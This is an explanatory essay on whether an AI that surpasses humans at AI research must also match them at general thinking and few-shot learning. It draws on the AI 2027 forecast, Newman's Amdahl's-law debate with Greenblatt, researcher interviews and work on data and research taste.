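# Must an AI that outperforms people at AI research also match them at general thinking and at learning from few examples?

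## What exactly is claimed, and where does the claim come from?

AI researchers work to make AI systems more capable. They think of changes to a model's design or training, write code to test them, run the experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. Forecasters are especially interested in AI systems that could do this job, because such a system could help build a better successor, which could in turn build the next one faster. How far the effects would spread beyond AI research depends partly on which abilities the research requires. Great skill at programming and running experiments may be enough, or the job may draw on nearly the whole range of human thinking, in which case a system that could do it could also do, or soon learn, most other intellectual work.

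In a 2025 comment on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers would probably need to match people at most fundamental cognitive tasks, including reasonably sample-efficient learning. Fundamental cognitive tasks are abilities that most intellectual work draws on, such as learning, remembering, planning and judging evidence, rather than expertise in a particular field. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Someone who can cook a decent omelette after watching a friend make two is more sample-efficient at it than someone who has to watch fifty. Greenblatt's comment appeared under a critique of a forecast called *AI 2027*. The claim's key term, "superhuman AI researcher", comes from that forecast.

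### The milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains its models above all to speed up its own research. In the scenario, its systems go during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. Kokotajlo and colleagues called this roughly their median guess and thought that events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

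The definitions come from a companion forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which divides the path to superintelligence into four milestones and assigns each a "progress multiplier". The multiplier is the number of weeks researchers would need, without AI help, to make the algorithmic progress they make in one week with it. *Takeoff Forecast* also estimates how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next with no AI help and no increase in computing power.

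| Milestone | What the system can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of AI research at the level of the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 | 15% chance of no gap at all; otherwise 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, on the same terms of speed and cost | 25 | 19 years |
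| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – |

"Vastly better" roughly means that, on a logarithmic scale of skill, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher.

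The full definition of a superhuman AI researcher also requires that the company be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing budget, and that each agent finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best human would. The system must have varied enough expertise to meet the same standard against other top researchers whose skills complement the best one's. The main thing it adds to a superhuman coder is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort and of interpreting their results. At one stage of the scenario, the fictional model Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste only equals that of a scientist at the company's 25th percentile.

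These conditions specify which job the system does, how fast it works, and how many copies of it run, but not how it learns.

### Newman's question and Greenblatt's answer

The exchange began when Steve Newman, a software engineer best known for the product that became Google Docs, doubted that AI could make research hundreds or thousands of times faster. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman (2025) based his doubt on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1 / (1 − *p*).

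In the comments under his post, Newman gave a numerical example of this. Suppose that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and that AI gives no real help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up at most 100 times, well short of the forecast's 250 and 2,000. One commenter accepted the arithmetic but replied that superhuman AI researchers run 30 times as fast as people, so even if they are no better than people at those ten activities, they finish them in a thirtieth of the time. That raises the maximum speedup from 100 to 3,000.

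The disagreement was largely about a definition. Newman had taken "AI researcher" to mean what a person with that job title does, and he assumed that much of the work of building a model falls outside that job. Greenblatt proposed that each milestone should refer to the system's weakest relevant ability, so a superhuman AI researcher would beat human researchers even at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work. One of the forecast's authors found this slightly too strict. In this author's view, the system could be worse than people at a few activities, but not by much, since it must still do the whole job 30 times faster. Greenblatt agreed that his reading allowed such weaknesses, as long as adding human researchers to the system would barely help.

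Newman then asked whether the term had to cover nearly all the human activities that go into AI development, including the work of people whose careers look nothing like a researcher's. The commenter said yes, and that such a system has to be better than humans at "basically everything except vision". Newman's follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), identifies the commenter as Ryan Greenblatt and says he did not co-write *AI 2027*, although Newman thought that comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland supported the broad interpretation. Forethought, a research organisation on whose board Greenblatt sits, lists him as chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

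Newman questioned the phrase "basically everything," asking whether the system must be a superhuman novelist to improve future models' creative writing and, if so, why it would not also need superhuman vision to improve their vision. Greenblatt answered that human researchers improve models' writing without being exceptional writers. He thought that expertise that people cannot pick up quickly on the job, outside machine learning and software engineering, is almost never important for building more capable AI, except perhaps for getting data from people.

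That changed his claim from one about knowledge to one about aptitude. As quoted above, the claim is now that the system must probably match humans at most fundamental cognitive tasks, including reasonably sample-efficient learning. A superhuman AI researcher might then know little tax law but would have the abilities a person needs to learn it.

### A strong and a weak version

Greenblatt qualified this sentence in brackets, saying that the system's learning should be sample-efficient, "or at least" competitive with human learning given the AI's structural advantages. An AI has these advantages because it is software. It can run as many copies, work at high speed, draw on very wide knowledge, and share a skill learned once with every copy. For example, a company that trains an AI to use a new accounting program can give the trained version to every copy at once, whereas human clerks would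 each have to learn the program.

The words in brackets split the claim into two versions. In the strong version, the system learns about as much from a given amount of experience as a person would. In the weak version, it may need far more experience, as long as its speed, copies and stored knowledge let it acquire the skill about as quickly and cheaply as people do.

An invented example shows how much the two versions differ. Suppose a person needs 20 attempts to become competent with an unfamiliar debugging tool and an AI needs 2,000. The AI falls short of the strong version by a factor of a hundred. But if its developer can run a thousand copies on two attempts each, train the model on the pooled results and distribute the new version the same day, the AI easily meets the weak version. Now suppose the skill is judging which ideas will still work in a training run that occupies a data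 centre for months. A company might carry out 20 such runs in several years, but it could not carry out 2,000. Unless the AI can learn the same judgement from practice that is easier to get, it fails the weak version too. The strong version therefore depends only on the learner, while the weak version also depends on how easily the AI can get practice in AI research.

Neither version gives a threshold, so two people could look at the same system and disagree about whether it confirms Greenblatt's claim. "Reasonably" sample-efficient could mean as efficient as people, or ten times worse. People are a demanding standard on some tasks. An interviewee in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* observed that a person can pick up the small rule behind a visual puzzle from one or two examples.

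The comment also leaves open which kind of learning has to be efficient. Language models learn in two ways. Learning in the weights permanently changes a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a developer trains a model on a large collection of Icelandic texts, the model writes better Icelandic in every later conversation. Learning in context draws on the text or experience of the current session and leaves the weights unchanged. If a user pastes in the house rules of a family card game, the model can play by them for the rest of the session, but someone has to supply them again in the next one.

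A model's sample efficiency can differ greatly between learning in training and learning in context. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports a common view that models need many examples to learn a concept in training but only a few to learn one in context. The essay questions the part about context, suggesting that examples in a prompt may only trigger an idea the model already learned in training. If so, quick learning in context is less like a person's mastery of a new subject than it appears. *AI 2027* relies more on updating the weights. In its scenario, OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day on data that the previous day's version generated. A human researcher uses one memory for both kinds of learning, so she can still use next year what she learned from a failed experiment this morning.

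### Definition, necessity or likelihood

"Probably need to" could express several kinds of claim, and different evidence bears on each.

The forecast gives little support to the idea that the claim is true by definition. If it were, no experiment could count against it. As quoted in Newman's original post, Kokotajlo and Lifland treat going from AI research to all cognitive tasks as a separate step, about half as large as the jump from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. Their later work, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), keeps the distinction. It describes a superhuman AI researcher as a system that can fully automate AI research and make all human researchers obsolete, and has a separate milestone for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A second milestone would be pointless if the two coincided by definition.

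Greenblatt's rule about the weakest ability does reintroduce a definition. If poor learning would hold research up, a system that learns poorly is not a superhuman AI researcher. That conditional is correct, but people who reject the claim deny that poor learning would hold research up once a system has enough speed, copies and stored knowledge.

The claim might instead be that efficient learning is necessary in practice, meaning that no one could realistically build a system that does the job without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this in one of their cases, where a research scientist needs data-efficient learning but a research engineer does not. On this reading, the claim would be false if a company built even one superhuman AI researcher that learned far less efficiently than people.

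Or the claim might be a forecast of which abilities are likely to arrive together. Greenblatt moved toward this reading in a footnote to his "basically everything" remark, where he called "has to" a bit strong. He thought he should have written that the system "will probably end up needing to be" competitive with the best human experts at basically everything other than vision, and better than them at the more central parts of AI research, "given the realistic capability profile" (a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses). He also expected full automation to come everywhere at around the same time, except for vision and physical tasks.

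The corrected sentence still contains the word "needing", so it keeps some claim of necessity. But it refers to a realistic profile, meaning the abilities of AIs that companies are likely to build, and abilities can rise together without depending on one another. For instance, larger models and broader training might improve both research taste and sample efficiency, even if good taste could exist without efficient learning. If so, a superhuman AI researcher that learned badly would surprise Greenblatt and lower confidence in his forecast, but it would not show that the forecast had been unreasonable. Uneven profiles are imaginable, since the scenario's Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems very fast, yet is bad at video games it has not played before.

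Greenblatt's considered position appears to be that a realistic AI that outperforms people at AI research would probably also match them at general thinking and at learning from few examples, with the weak version as a fallback. The comment gives no argument for the part about learning.

### What follows if the claim is true

Greenblatt inferred that such systems can probably learn to do arbitrary things quickly and easily. A person with good general aptitude but no knowledge of accountancy can become an accountant in, say, three years. A system with the same aptitude that studies 30 times as fast would need a little over a month, if nothing in the course forces it to wait, and its owner could then copy the trained system. Developers would not have to build accountancy into the system beforehand. Greenblatt therefore expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive at basically the same time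 as a "superhuman blind remote worker", a system that could do any job a person can do remotely without sight. He excluded niche expertise that requires extensive contact with people or the physical world to acquire.

Lifland used a similar argument when another commenter complained that the forecast said too little about why skill at AI research should carry over to other domains. He gave two reasons, which Newman's follow-up reproduces. First, a system that is superhuman at long projects across diverse situations would seem to need planning and persistence skills that transfer well to other fields. Second, once AIs have superhuman data efficiency, they can very quickly pick up whatever knowledge a new task requires. He conceded that the forecast had not justified the step thoroughly, because its authors had not got around to it. Only the second reason depends on AIs becoming good learners.

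Greenblatt's inference also depends on which version of the claim is true. The strong version supports it directly, since a system that learns from a few examples can do so in accountancy as well as in machine learning. The weak version supports it only where the structural advantages still help. A system that made up for slow learning with millions of automatically checked coding exercises has shown that it can master work that offers that kind of practice. A trade negotiator sees a handful of negotiations a year, cannot replay any of them, and may wait years to find out whether a concession was wise. The weak version supports the conclusion that the system "can soon learn almost anything" only if most other work allows plentiful practice with quick feedback, or if skills from AI research transfer to it.

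Newman accepted the broad definition and withdrew his argument from Amdahl's law for the period after each milestone, though he still found the very high multipliers hard to believe. But if a superhuman AI researcher is close to superhuman at everything, people must build that broadly capable system without a superhuman AI researcher to help them, and he thought he might have to raise his estimate of how long that would take.

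## How much of human thinking does AI research use?

Newman accepted the broad definition of a superhuman AI researcher before anyone had worked out how much it covered. He had never worked at an AI company and knew of no public list of the jobs involved in producing a better model. A reader named roottwo made a first attempt at such a list, with six activities, in the comments under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

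| Activity | What it includes | Abilities it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Core algorithmic research | Choosing research questions, designing and running experiments, interpreting findings | Abstract reasoning, planning, judging evidence |
| Engineering | Building and maintaining the software that trains a model on many machines at once | Programming, tracing faults, keeping a large system in mind |
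| Data work | Collecting, filtering and cleaning data, hiring people to write or check it, generating synthetic data | Judging quality, statistics, some knowledge of the subject matter |
| Safety research and evaluation | Attacking models to find weaknesses, studying their inner workings, building tests | Reasoning about unfamiliar behaviour, deciding what to measure |
| Product work | Designing what users see, legal compliance, marketing | Understanding customers, law, persuasion |
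| Physical computing | Buying chips, building and running data centres, securing power | Negotiation, logistics, manual work |

The list is shorter if the question is only how fast a company can improve its models internally. A reply in the thread set aside data work, safety research and evaluation, and product work, leaving core research, engineering and physical computing.

Product work is easy to leave out, because a company can train and test its next model before anyone designs an app around it. Safety research and evaluation is harder to drop. A reckless company could skip the search for dangerous behaviour, but it would still need tests to tell whether a change had made its model better, so building those tests belongs with core research. Only part of the work on physical computing can be left out. Some forecasts concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software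 improvements keep accelerating progress on roughly fixed hardware. These forecasts exclude new chips and buildings by definition, but someone must still keep the existing machines working.

Data work is the most doubtful thing to leave out of AI research. Lifland wanted to treat data collection separately because he thought researchers and engineers mostly don't do it themselves. Newman, in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, expected fields such as health care to need their own ways of producing data and judging a model's answers, probably with help from experts. If he is right, a company that hands over its research to AIs will still need to get a good deal of medical and legal knowledge from somewhere.

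AI research without marketing, contracts and construction no longer requires several human abilities, such as persuading customers or handling equipment. Whether a superhuman AI researcher must match people at most fundamental cognitive tasks then depends on which mental abilities core research, engineering and data work require.

### What researchers said about their work in 2024

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research organisation Epoch AI. They described a loop in which they form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it and analyse the results. This loop often contains smaller ones. For example, a researcher testing a new model design may hit a bug or a strange result, guess at the cause, and set up a second experiment to check the guess before returning to the first.

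The parts of the loop take very different amounts of time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and slow. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter a great deal, although these seem to take little time. One said that picking an unimportant topic at the start largely determines how the rest of the project will go.

The interviewees expected planning and the analysis of results to be the hardest parts to automate. Their reasons were reliability, open-ended planning, keeping track of a lot of information at once, novelty, and what Owen calls deep reasoning, which includes working out in advance how a design decision will affect distant parts of a system. Some of the knowledge involved is hard to find in writing. One interviewee spent much of their time fixing problems in large computing clusters, work that would never appear in a typical research paper. Another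 had reverse-engineered AI chips to write faster code for them.

Their forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2024 they were judging coding assistants such as Copilot, and one called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound for the next five years. Their account of the work itself should stay relevant for longer, though it rests on one-hour conversations with eight people. Newman objected that it covers only the experimental loop and leaves out building tests, data sets and simulated training environments. Owen argues that research on data sets follows the same loop, because someone has to decide what would make a data set better, build it, train a model on it and interpret the results.

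The interviews moderately support Greenblatt's claim. These researchers found it hardest to imagine automating open-ended planning and reasoning about new situations, which most other intellectual work also needs. But eight people's sense of what is difficult is weak evidence about which abilities a machine must have together. One interviewee thought that writing the code yourself is part of how you come to understand an experiment. If so, it would be risky to treat engineering and judgement as separate skills.

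### Why one weak ability can hold up the rest

Amdahl's law, the formula behind Newman's original doubts, shows why the breadth of AIs' abilities matters so much for speed. Suppose a research project takes people 100 weeks and AIs can take over 95% of it. Even if the AIs did their part instantly, the other five weeks would remain, so the project could go at most 20 times as fast. If they do their part 30 times as fast as people, the 95 weeks shrink to a little over three, and the whole project takes about eight weeks, which is roughly 12 times as fast.

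People now account for about five of those eight weeks. Making the AIs another ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 12 to 19. Teaching them to do the missing 5% of the work, still at the original factor of 30, would raise it to 30. At this point the company would gain more from one mediocre new ability than from a large improvement in what its AIs already do well.

The formula assumes that the tasks stay the same and that each remains as necessary as before, but research is often more flexible. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the example of an AI that chooses experiments superbly but doesn't speed up implementing them, which takes half of researchers' time. Under the formula, this AI could at most double the pace of research. But if its experiments are also five times as informative, the company needs only a fifth as many. The remaining half of the work then shrinks to a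 tenth of the original total, and research goes ten times as fast. Newman replied that AI research involves many kinds of work and that better choices in one place cannot make up for every weakness elsewhere.

A company can also use quantity to make up for quality. Newman accepted that AIs can generate many attempts and keep the best, provided that someone or something can recognise it. He thought this would fail where the AIs' judgement is the weak point, since many AIs that choose experiments quickly but badly might be of very little use. A company can also change the kind of research it does. In the AI Futures Project's account of its model, Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to turn to research that needs more thinking and less computing power.

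One commenter countered with an example in which people would need a year for each of 199 activities, done in parallel, and a century for one more. An AI that is half as good as people at some of the 199 but a hundred times better at the last one could finish everything in two years. Newman answered that nobody has identified a single activity that slows human researchers this much. Still, the example shows that matching people at every activity isn't strictly necessary, because an AI might save more time on the slowest activity than it loses on the others.

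A step is much harder to work around if every project needs it and mistakes in it are hard to notice. Deciding whether an experimental result is real is probably such a step. If AIs regularly mistake noise for progress, running more of them produces more false discoveries, and the company builds its next model on those discoveries. A superhuman AI researcher therefore has to be competent at every step that its developer can't avoid, shrink or hand to someone else. That is a strong requirement, but it leaves open how many human abilities those steps involve.

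### Creative writing and vision

Human researchers can improve a model's writing without being exceptional writers, partly because general methods improve many skills at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), an episode about objections to his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. He notes that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to do better at machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too, without anyone needing to be a painter.

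Vision is a tougher test of the claim because sight is one of the most fundamental human cognitive abilities, but Greenblatt exempts it. He wouldn't be very surprised if processing video turned out to be harder for AIs than almost everything else, and he thinks there are many ways to improve a model's vision without having superhuman vision. To improve an image classifier, for example, a researcher needs a large set of correctly labeled pictures and a program that counts the model's mistakes, and even a blind researcher could read that count.

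So an AI can lack even a fundamental ability if data and a score make up for it. Creative writing has plenty of data but no agreed score. Greenblatt conceded that this makes the case messy, but he thought the huge amount of text on the internet would be enough to train a superhuman writer without a good understanding of creative writing. Newman was less confident. He didn't see how a company could quickly improve a model at subjective tasks if the model's output is hard to judge, no matter how much of its research the company had automated.

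One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, raised a more general version of this worry. She argued that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning fuzzy concepts into something that researchers can measure and that models can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and that researchers can invent more, such as how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. But if Wu is right, a superhuman AI researcher doesn't need to be able to write a good novel, but it does need to know what makes one good, or at least whom to ask and how to use their answers, which would be difficult for someone with no feeling for fiction.

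### What improving the data has required

A 2026 experiment by Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, offers some evidence on whether improving a model's data takes knowledge of many fields. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports the results. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They then calculated how much less computation it took to reach the same score with a newer recipe or collection.

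Better data improved efficiency more than better recipes did. At the largest computing budget tested, 10^19 arithmetic operations, the newest data improved efficiency 12-fold over the 2019 data, while the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold over the 2019 recipe. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent. Across all combinations of recipe and data, adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

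How the data improved matters more for Greenblatt's claim. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the makers of open collections were starting from scrapes of the whole internet and training classifiers to predict which pages would make a model better. That work takes statistics, engineering and a willingness to try things, but no knowledge of the pages' subjects. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast report, Greenblatt said automated researchers could test many such changes by training models on different data and comparing them. Patel also concludes that these gains came from work machine learning researchers can do without being experts in anything else.

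The experiment supports this only for general web text. One of the collections, the Pile, includes research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, and it did much worse than the simple 2019 collection. Patel and Han think the benchmarks may have largely missed the benefit of such material. For the same reason, their tests could easily have missed what a lawyer or a doctor might add to a model's training. They also didn't test synthetic data or data written by human experts, although Patel later listed better methods for making synthetic data among the main improvements.

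The models were also tiny by current standards. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can hardly measure. Still, other writers have reached similar conclusions about data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers it possible that most software progress comes from better data, and that a few changes whose benefits grow with scale account for much of the rest.

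The 2025 essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* compares Llama 2, a language model trained on mostly random web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody counts that as intelligence. Someone had to decide that mathematics was worth more than old forum posts. That choice was easy, but a system fully in charge of training its successor would face harder ones, such as how much tactful conversation is worth relative to chemistry. It could do much of the filtering with narrow technical skills, but it would still need broad judgement to decide what its successor should be good at.

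### Research taste

In the AI Futures Model, AIs need two skills to automate AI research, coding and research taste. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

The model gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, meaning that experiments produce 3.7 times as much value when the second researcher chooses and interprets them. It calculates research effort by multiplying taste by the rate at which the company runs experiments. Doubling taste therefore helps as much as doubling that rate, without requiring extra chips.

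Small disagreements about this scale become large ones when forecasters extend it beyond the human range. If the best human has a taste of 3.7 and the pattern continues, a superintelligent AI researcher, with its doubled lead, would get about 14 times (3.7 squared) as much from each experiment as the best human. Greenblatt guessed that the median employee of an AI company is about ten times worse than the best at using computing power, which gives a factor of 100 instead. The two estimates don't measure exactly the same thing, and the model caps taste. But nobody has observed a researcher outside the human range, so either extrapolation could be badly wrong.

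The AI Futures Project also asks whether taste could drive an intelligence explosion without more computing power or better coding. As AIs improve, they choose better experiments, which helps them improve further, but new ideas also become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, the second effect is stronger, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the first effect is stronger, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

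These figures look more precise than the evidence behind them justifies. To estimate how quickly AIs' taste will improve, the forecasters looked at how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on various other measures. Kokotajlo also writes that they currently guess an AI's skill at choosing experiments from the length of the coding tasks it can complete. That guess would be much too high for a system that is excellent at long coding tasks but poor at choosing experiments.

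The model's use of a single number for taste also matters for the question of breadth. In the comments under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland argued that research taste does not depend on many separate sub-activities, and he asked Newman for examples of sub-activities whose underlying abilities aren't closely correlated. He also thought that taste transfers fairly well between fields, though expertise helps. If so, an AI with superb taste in AI research should also have good judgement about other research, as we would expect from Greenblatt's claim.

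But people with excellent taste in one field can be poor judges in another, at least until they have spent some time in it. Much of a good AI researcher's taste may be knowledge such as which improvements in small models tend to disappear in large ones. That would be of little use in choosing experiments in cell biology. The AI Futures Model can't show whether taste in one field carries over to another, because it represents taste as a single quantity. Its authors also describe its conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough.

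### Are humans the right standard?

Greenblatt measures breadth by comparison with people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject that measure in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence isn't general at all. In their view, evolution made people good at what survival required, and people mistake this range for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is far better than other people but weak next to a good chess program, and such programs are no longer particularly hard to write.

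Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. They say the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

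Greenblatt's claim doesn't depend on whether people are general, because it requires an AI to match people either way. The evolutionary point is a bigger problem for him. People evolved a whole set of abilities because our ancestors needed all of them, but AI research may need only some. If so, an AI could be worse than people at recognising faces or judging the mood of a group without being any worse at research. It could also benefit from abilities no person has, such as holding the results of ten thousand experiments in mind at once.

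The chess example raises the further possibility that people are bad at AI research. If so, a fairly narrow system might outperform the best human researcher, just as chess programs beat Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to generally perform best. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and doubt that a single AI asked to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

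However, chess and protein folding have fixed goals. The researchers Owen interviewed described work in which the problem keeps changing as bugs and unexpected results lead them to questions they hadn't planned to ask. An AI that specialized in such work would have to handle unfamiliar problems well, which is much of what people mean by general intelligence. This weakens the chess comparison as an objection to Greenblatt, although it doesn't show that research uses all the abilities that make up human thinking.

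Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure an AI by how fast it learns new skills instead of by human-level performance. That removes the long checklist of human abilities but makes the other half of Greenblatt's claim, about learning, more important. Their measure fits the weak version of that half better than the strong one because it counts time rather than examples. The AI that needs 2,000 attempts with the debugging tool can still score well if it gets through them fast enough.

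## Why might research demand learning from few examples?

Greenblatt's comment didn't explain why a superhuman AI researcher would need to learn efficiently. Most of the reasons other writers have offered start from a difference between research and the tasks AI companies use in bulk to train models. A model can attempt a coding exercise thousands of times and find out immediately whether each attempt works, but a researcher deciding whether to change the design of a company's next flagship model may face that decision once a year.

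### Large training runs are rare

An AI company can train many small models but only a few at the full size of its best ones, because each full-size run uses much of its hardware for weeks or months. The full-size runs are especially informative because they show whether an idea still works at the scale where the company will use it.

Each flagship training run also tests many changes at once. Suppose a company makes ten changes to its training recipe between one flagship model and the next. Each change can be present or absent, so there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the company sees the result of only one. If the new model performs worse than expected, its final score doesn't show which change was responsible. Researchers have to work that out from smaller experiments, how the training run progressed and their general understanding of such models.

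An essay on experimentation, *You can’t skip exploration*, attributes research output to how many experiments researchers run, how much general insight they draw from each, and how well they choose informative ones. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays roughly fixed, so adding AIs does little to increase the number of large experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the dependence on compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. If large experiments limit progress, AIs can speed it up only by choosing those experiments better or learning more from each.

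Small training runs make the scarcity of full-scale runs less of a problem. For the price of one full-scale run, a company can do a thousand runs that each cost a thousandth as much, and it can test an idea at several sizes to see whether the benefit grows or shrinks. An AI that needs many examples to learn can get plenty of practice this way, and it would go wrong mainly where results from small models don't hold for large ones. Each full-scale run also provides many measurements, since the company can track the model's errors throughout training and test hundreds of skills afterwards. The scarcity of large runs therefore makes efficient learning an advantage, but it doesn't show that an AI must match people at it. Human researchers see no more of these runs than the AIs do, and an AI that learned less from each one could still be better at everything else.

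### Verdicts on research projects come late

Research taste is hard to acquire for a similar reason. *My research process*, a guide for new researchers, compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that is short of training data. Researchers often know within hours or days whether an experiment they designed gave a clear result, but they may wait months or years to find out whether they chose a good research problem. At two projects a year, they learn how only 20 of their choices turned out in a decade. Even those outcomes are ambiguous, because a good idea can fail through poor execution and a bad one can succeed by luck.

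The guide recommends learning more from each verdict, for instance by writing down a prediction beforehand and working out afterwards why it was wrong. It also recommends other sources of data. The best is a mentor, who can answer in a minute a question that a project would take months to settle. Newcomers can guess the mentor's advice before asking for it and study the cases where they guessed wrong. Published papers also help, although they are skewed towards successful work.

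People don't learn research taste only from their own few projects, and AIs needn't either. Models have already read many papers, and a company could add its research logs and interviews with its best researchers. *You can't skip exploration* expects this material to give an AI some initial taste, but cautions that people usually learn more from doing research than from reading about it. The essay also describes taste as a kind of capital that loses value as a field moves on. For example, knowing which transformer variants are worth testing won't help much once the field stops using transformers.

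This loss could matter more when research speeds up. Suppose a research group gets *n* verdicts a year and gains *e* units of taste from each, while a share *d* of its taste goes out of date every year. Its taste levels off at *e* × *n* / *d*, where gains equal losses. With 20 verdicts a year, one unit from each, and a fifth of its taste going out of date, that level is 100. If AIs speed up the field so much that four fifths goes out of date each year, and the group still gets 20 verdicts, the level falls to 25. To return to 100, the group would have to get four times as many verdicts or learn four times as much from each.

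In this calculation, getting more verdicts helps as much as learning more from each one. Late feedback alone therefore doesn't make human-level efficiency necessary, at least for projects that need little computing power, because many copies of an AI could work on them at the same time. The case for needing that efficiency is stronger for projects that depend on large training runs, because the company can't multiply those verdicts and its AIs have to learn more from the few they get.

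### Some knowledge exists only inside one company

An engineer who joins an AI company may learn in her first month that one group of machines drops connections under heavy load, that a setting in the code has a misleading name, and that the team's favourite test gave false results last spring. None of this is in a textbook, and each lesson may come from a single incident. One of Owen's interviewees spent much of their time on this kind of problem with computing clusters.

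*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* counts learning to drive, learning a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem as kinds of sample efficiency, and asks whether they are all the same skill. If they aren't, a model could grasp a mathematical trick quickly and still take far too long to learn how a new workplace operates.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, thinks the need for knowledge that is hard to obtain will slow an intelligence explosion, as the AI news outlet Transformer reports in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. AI research involves many skills that take experience to learn, from designing experiments to running enormous computing clusters, and much of the relevant knowledge is in individual people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, adds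 that even enormous gains in sample efficiency don't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. This is awkward for both sides of the debate, because even a superb learner still needs the chance to practise.

That chance is easier to get in AI research than in most work. The AIs would work inside the company, whose engineers could give them the code, logs and message history and watch where they went wrong. Reed himself treats coding as an exception to his argument, because written code is the work itself, whereas a book about negotiation only describes negotiating.

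An AI can also retain a good deal of local knowledge without any change to its weights, by keeping a file of notes and reading it at the start of each session. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such notes, together with better use of long contexts, will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, tends to treat notes at the start of its context as important even when they are irrelevant to the task.

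Notes work well for facts, such as "these machines drop connections", but less well for skills that experts find hard to put into words, such as telling from the shape of a graph that a training run is about to fail.

This argument does show that the AI must learn some things from few examples, because nobody can supply a thousand examples of something that happened once. But it only has to pick up a fact from one or two mentions and use it sensibly later, and learning in context may be enough for that. Its training could still require far more examples than human learning does.

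### New techniques arrive without textbooks

The most developed argument concerns methods that nobody has used before. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls the resources needed to master them a "paradigm tax". The argument starts at AI-human parity, the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers.

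Forethought expects the AIs' abilities to be very uneven at that point. They would be faster, more knowledgeable and far more numerous than people, but they would need much more data to learn a new skill, and what they learned would transfer less well to new situations. Today's models have both weaknesses, and they learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. Forethought is less confident in this forecast if parity is still a decade away, because by then a different kind of AI might have different weaknesses.

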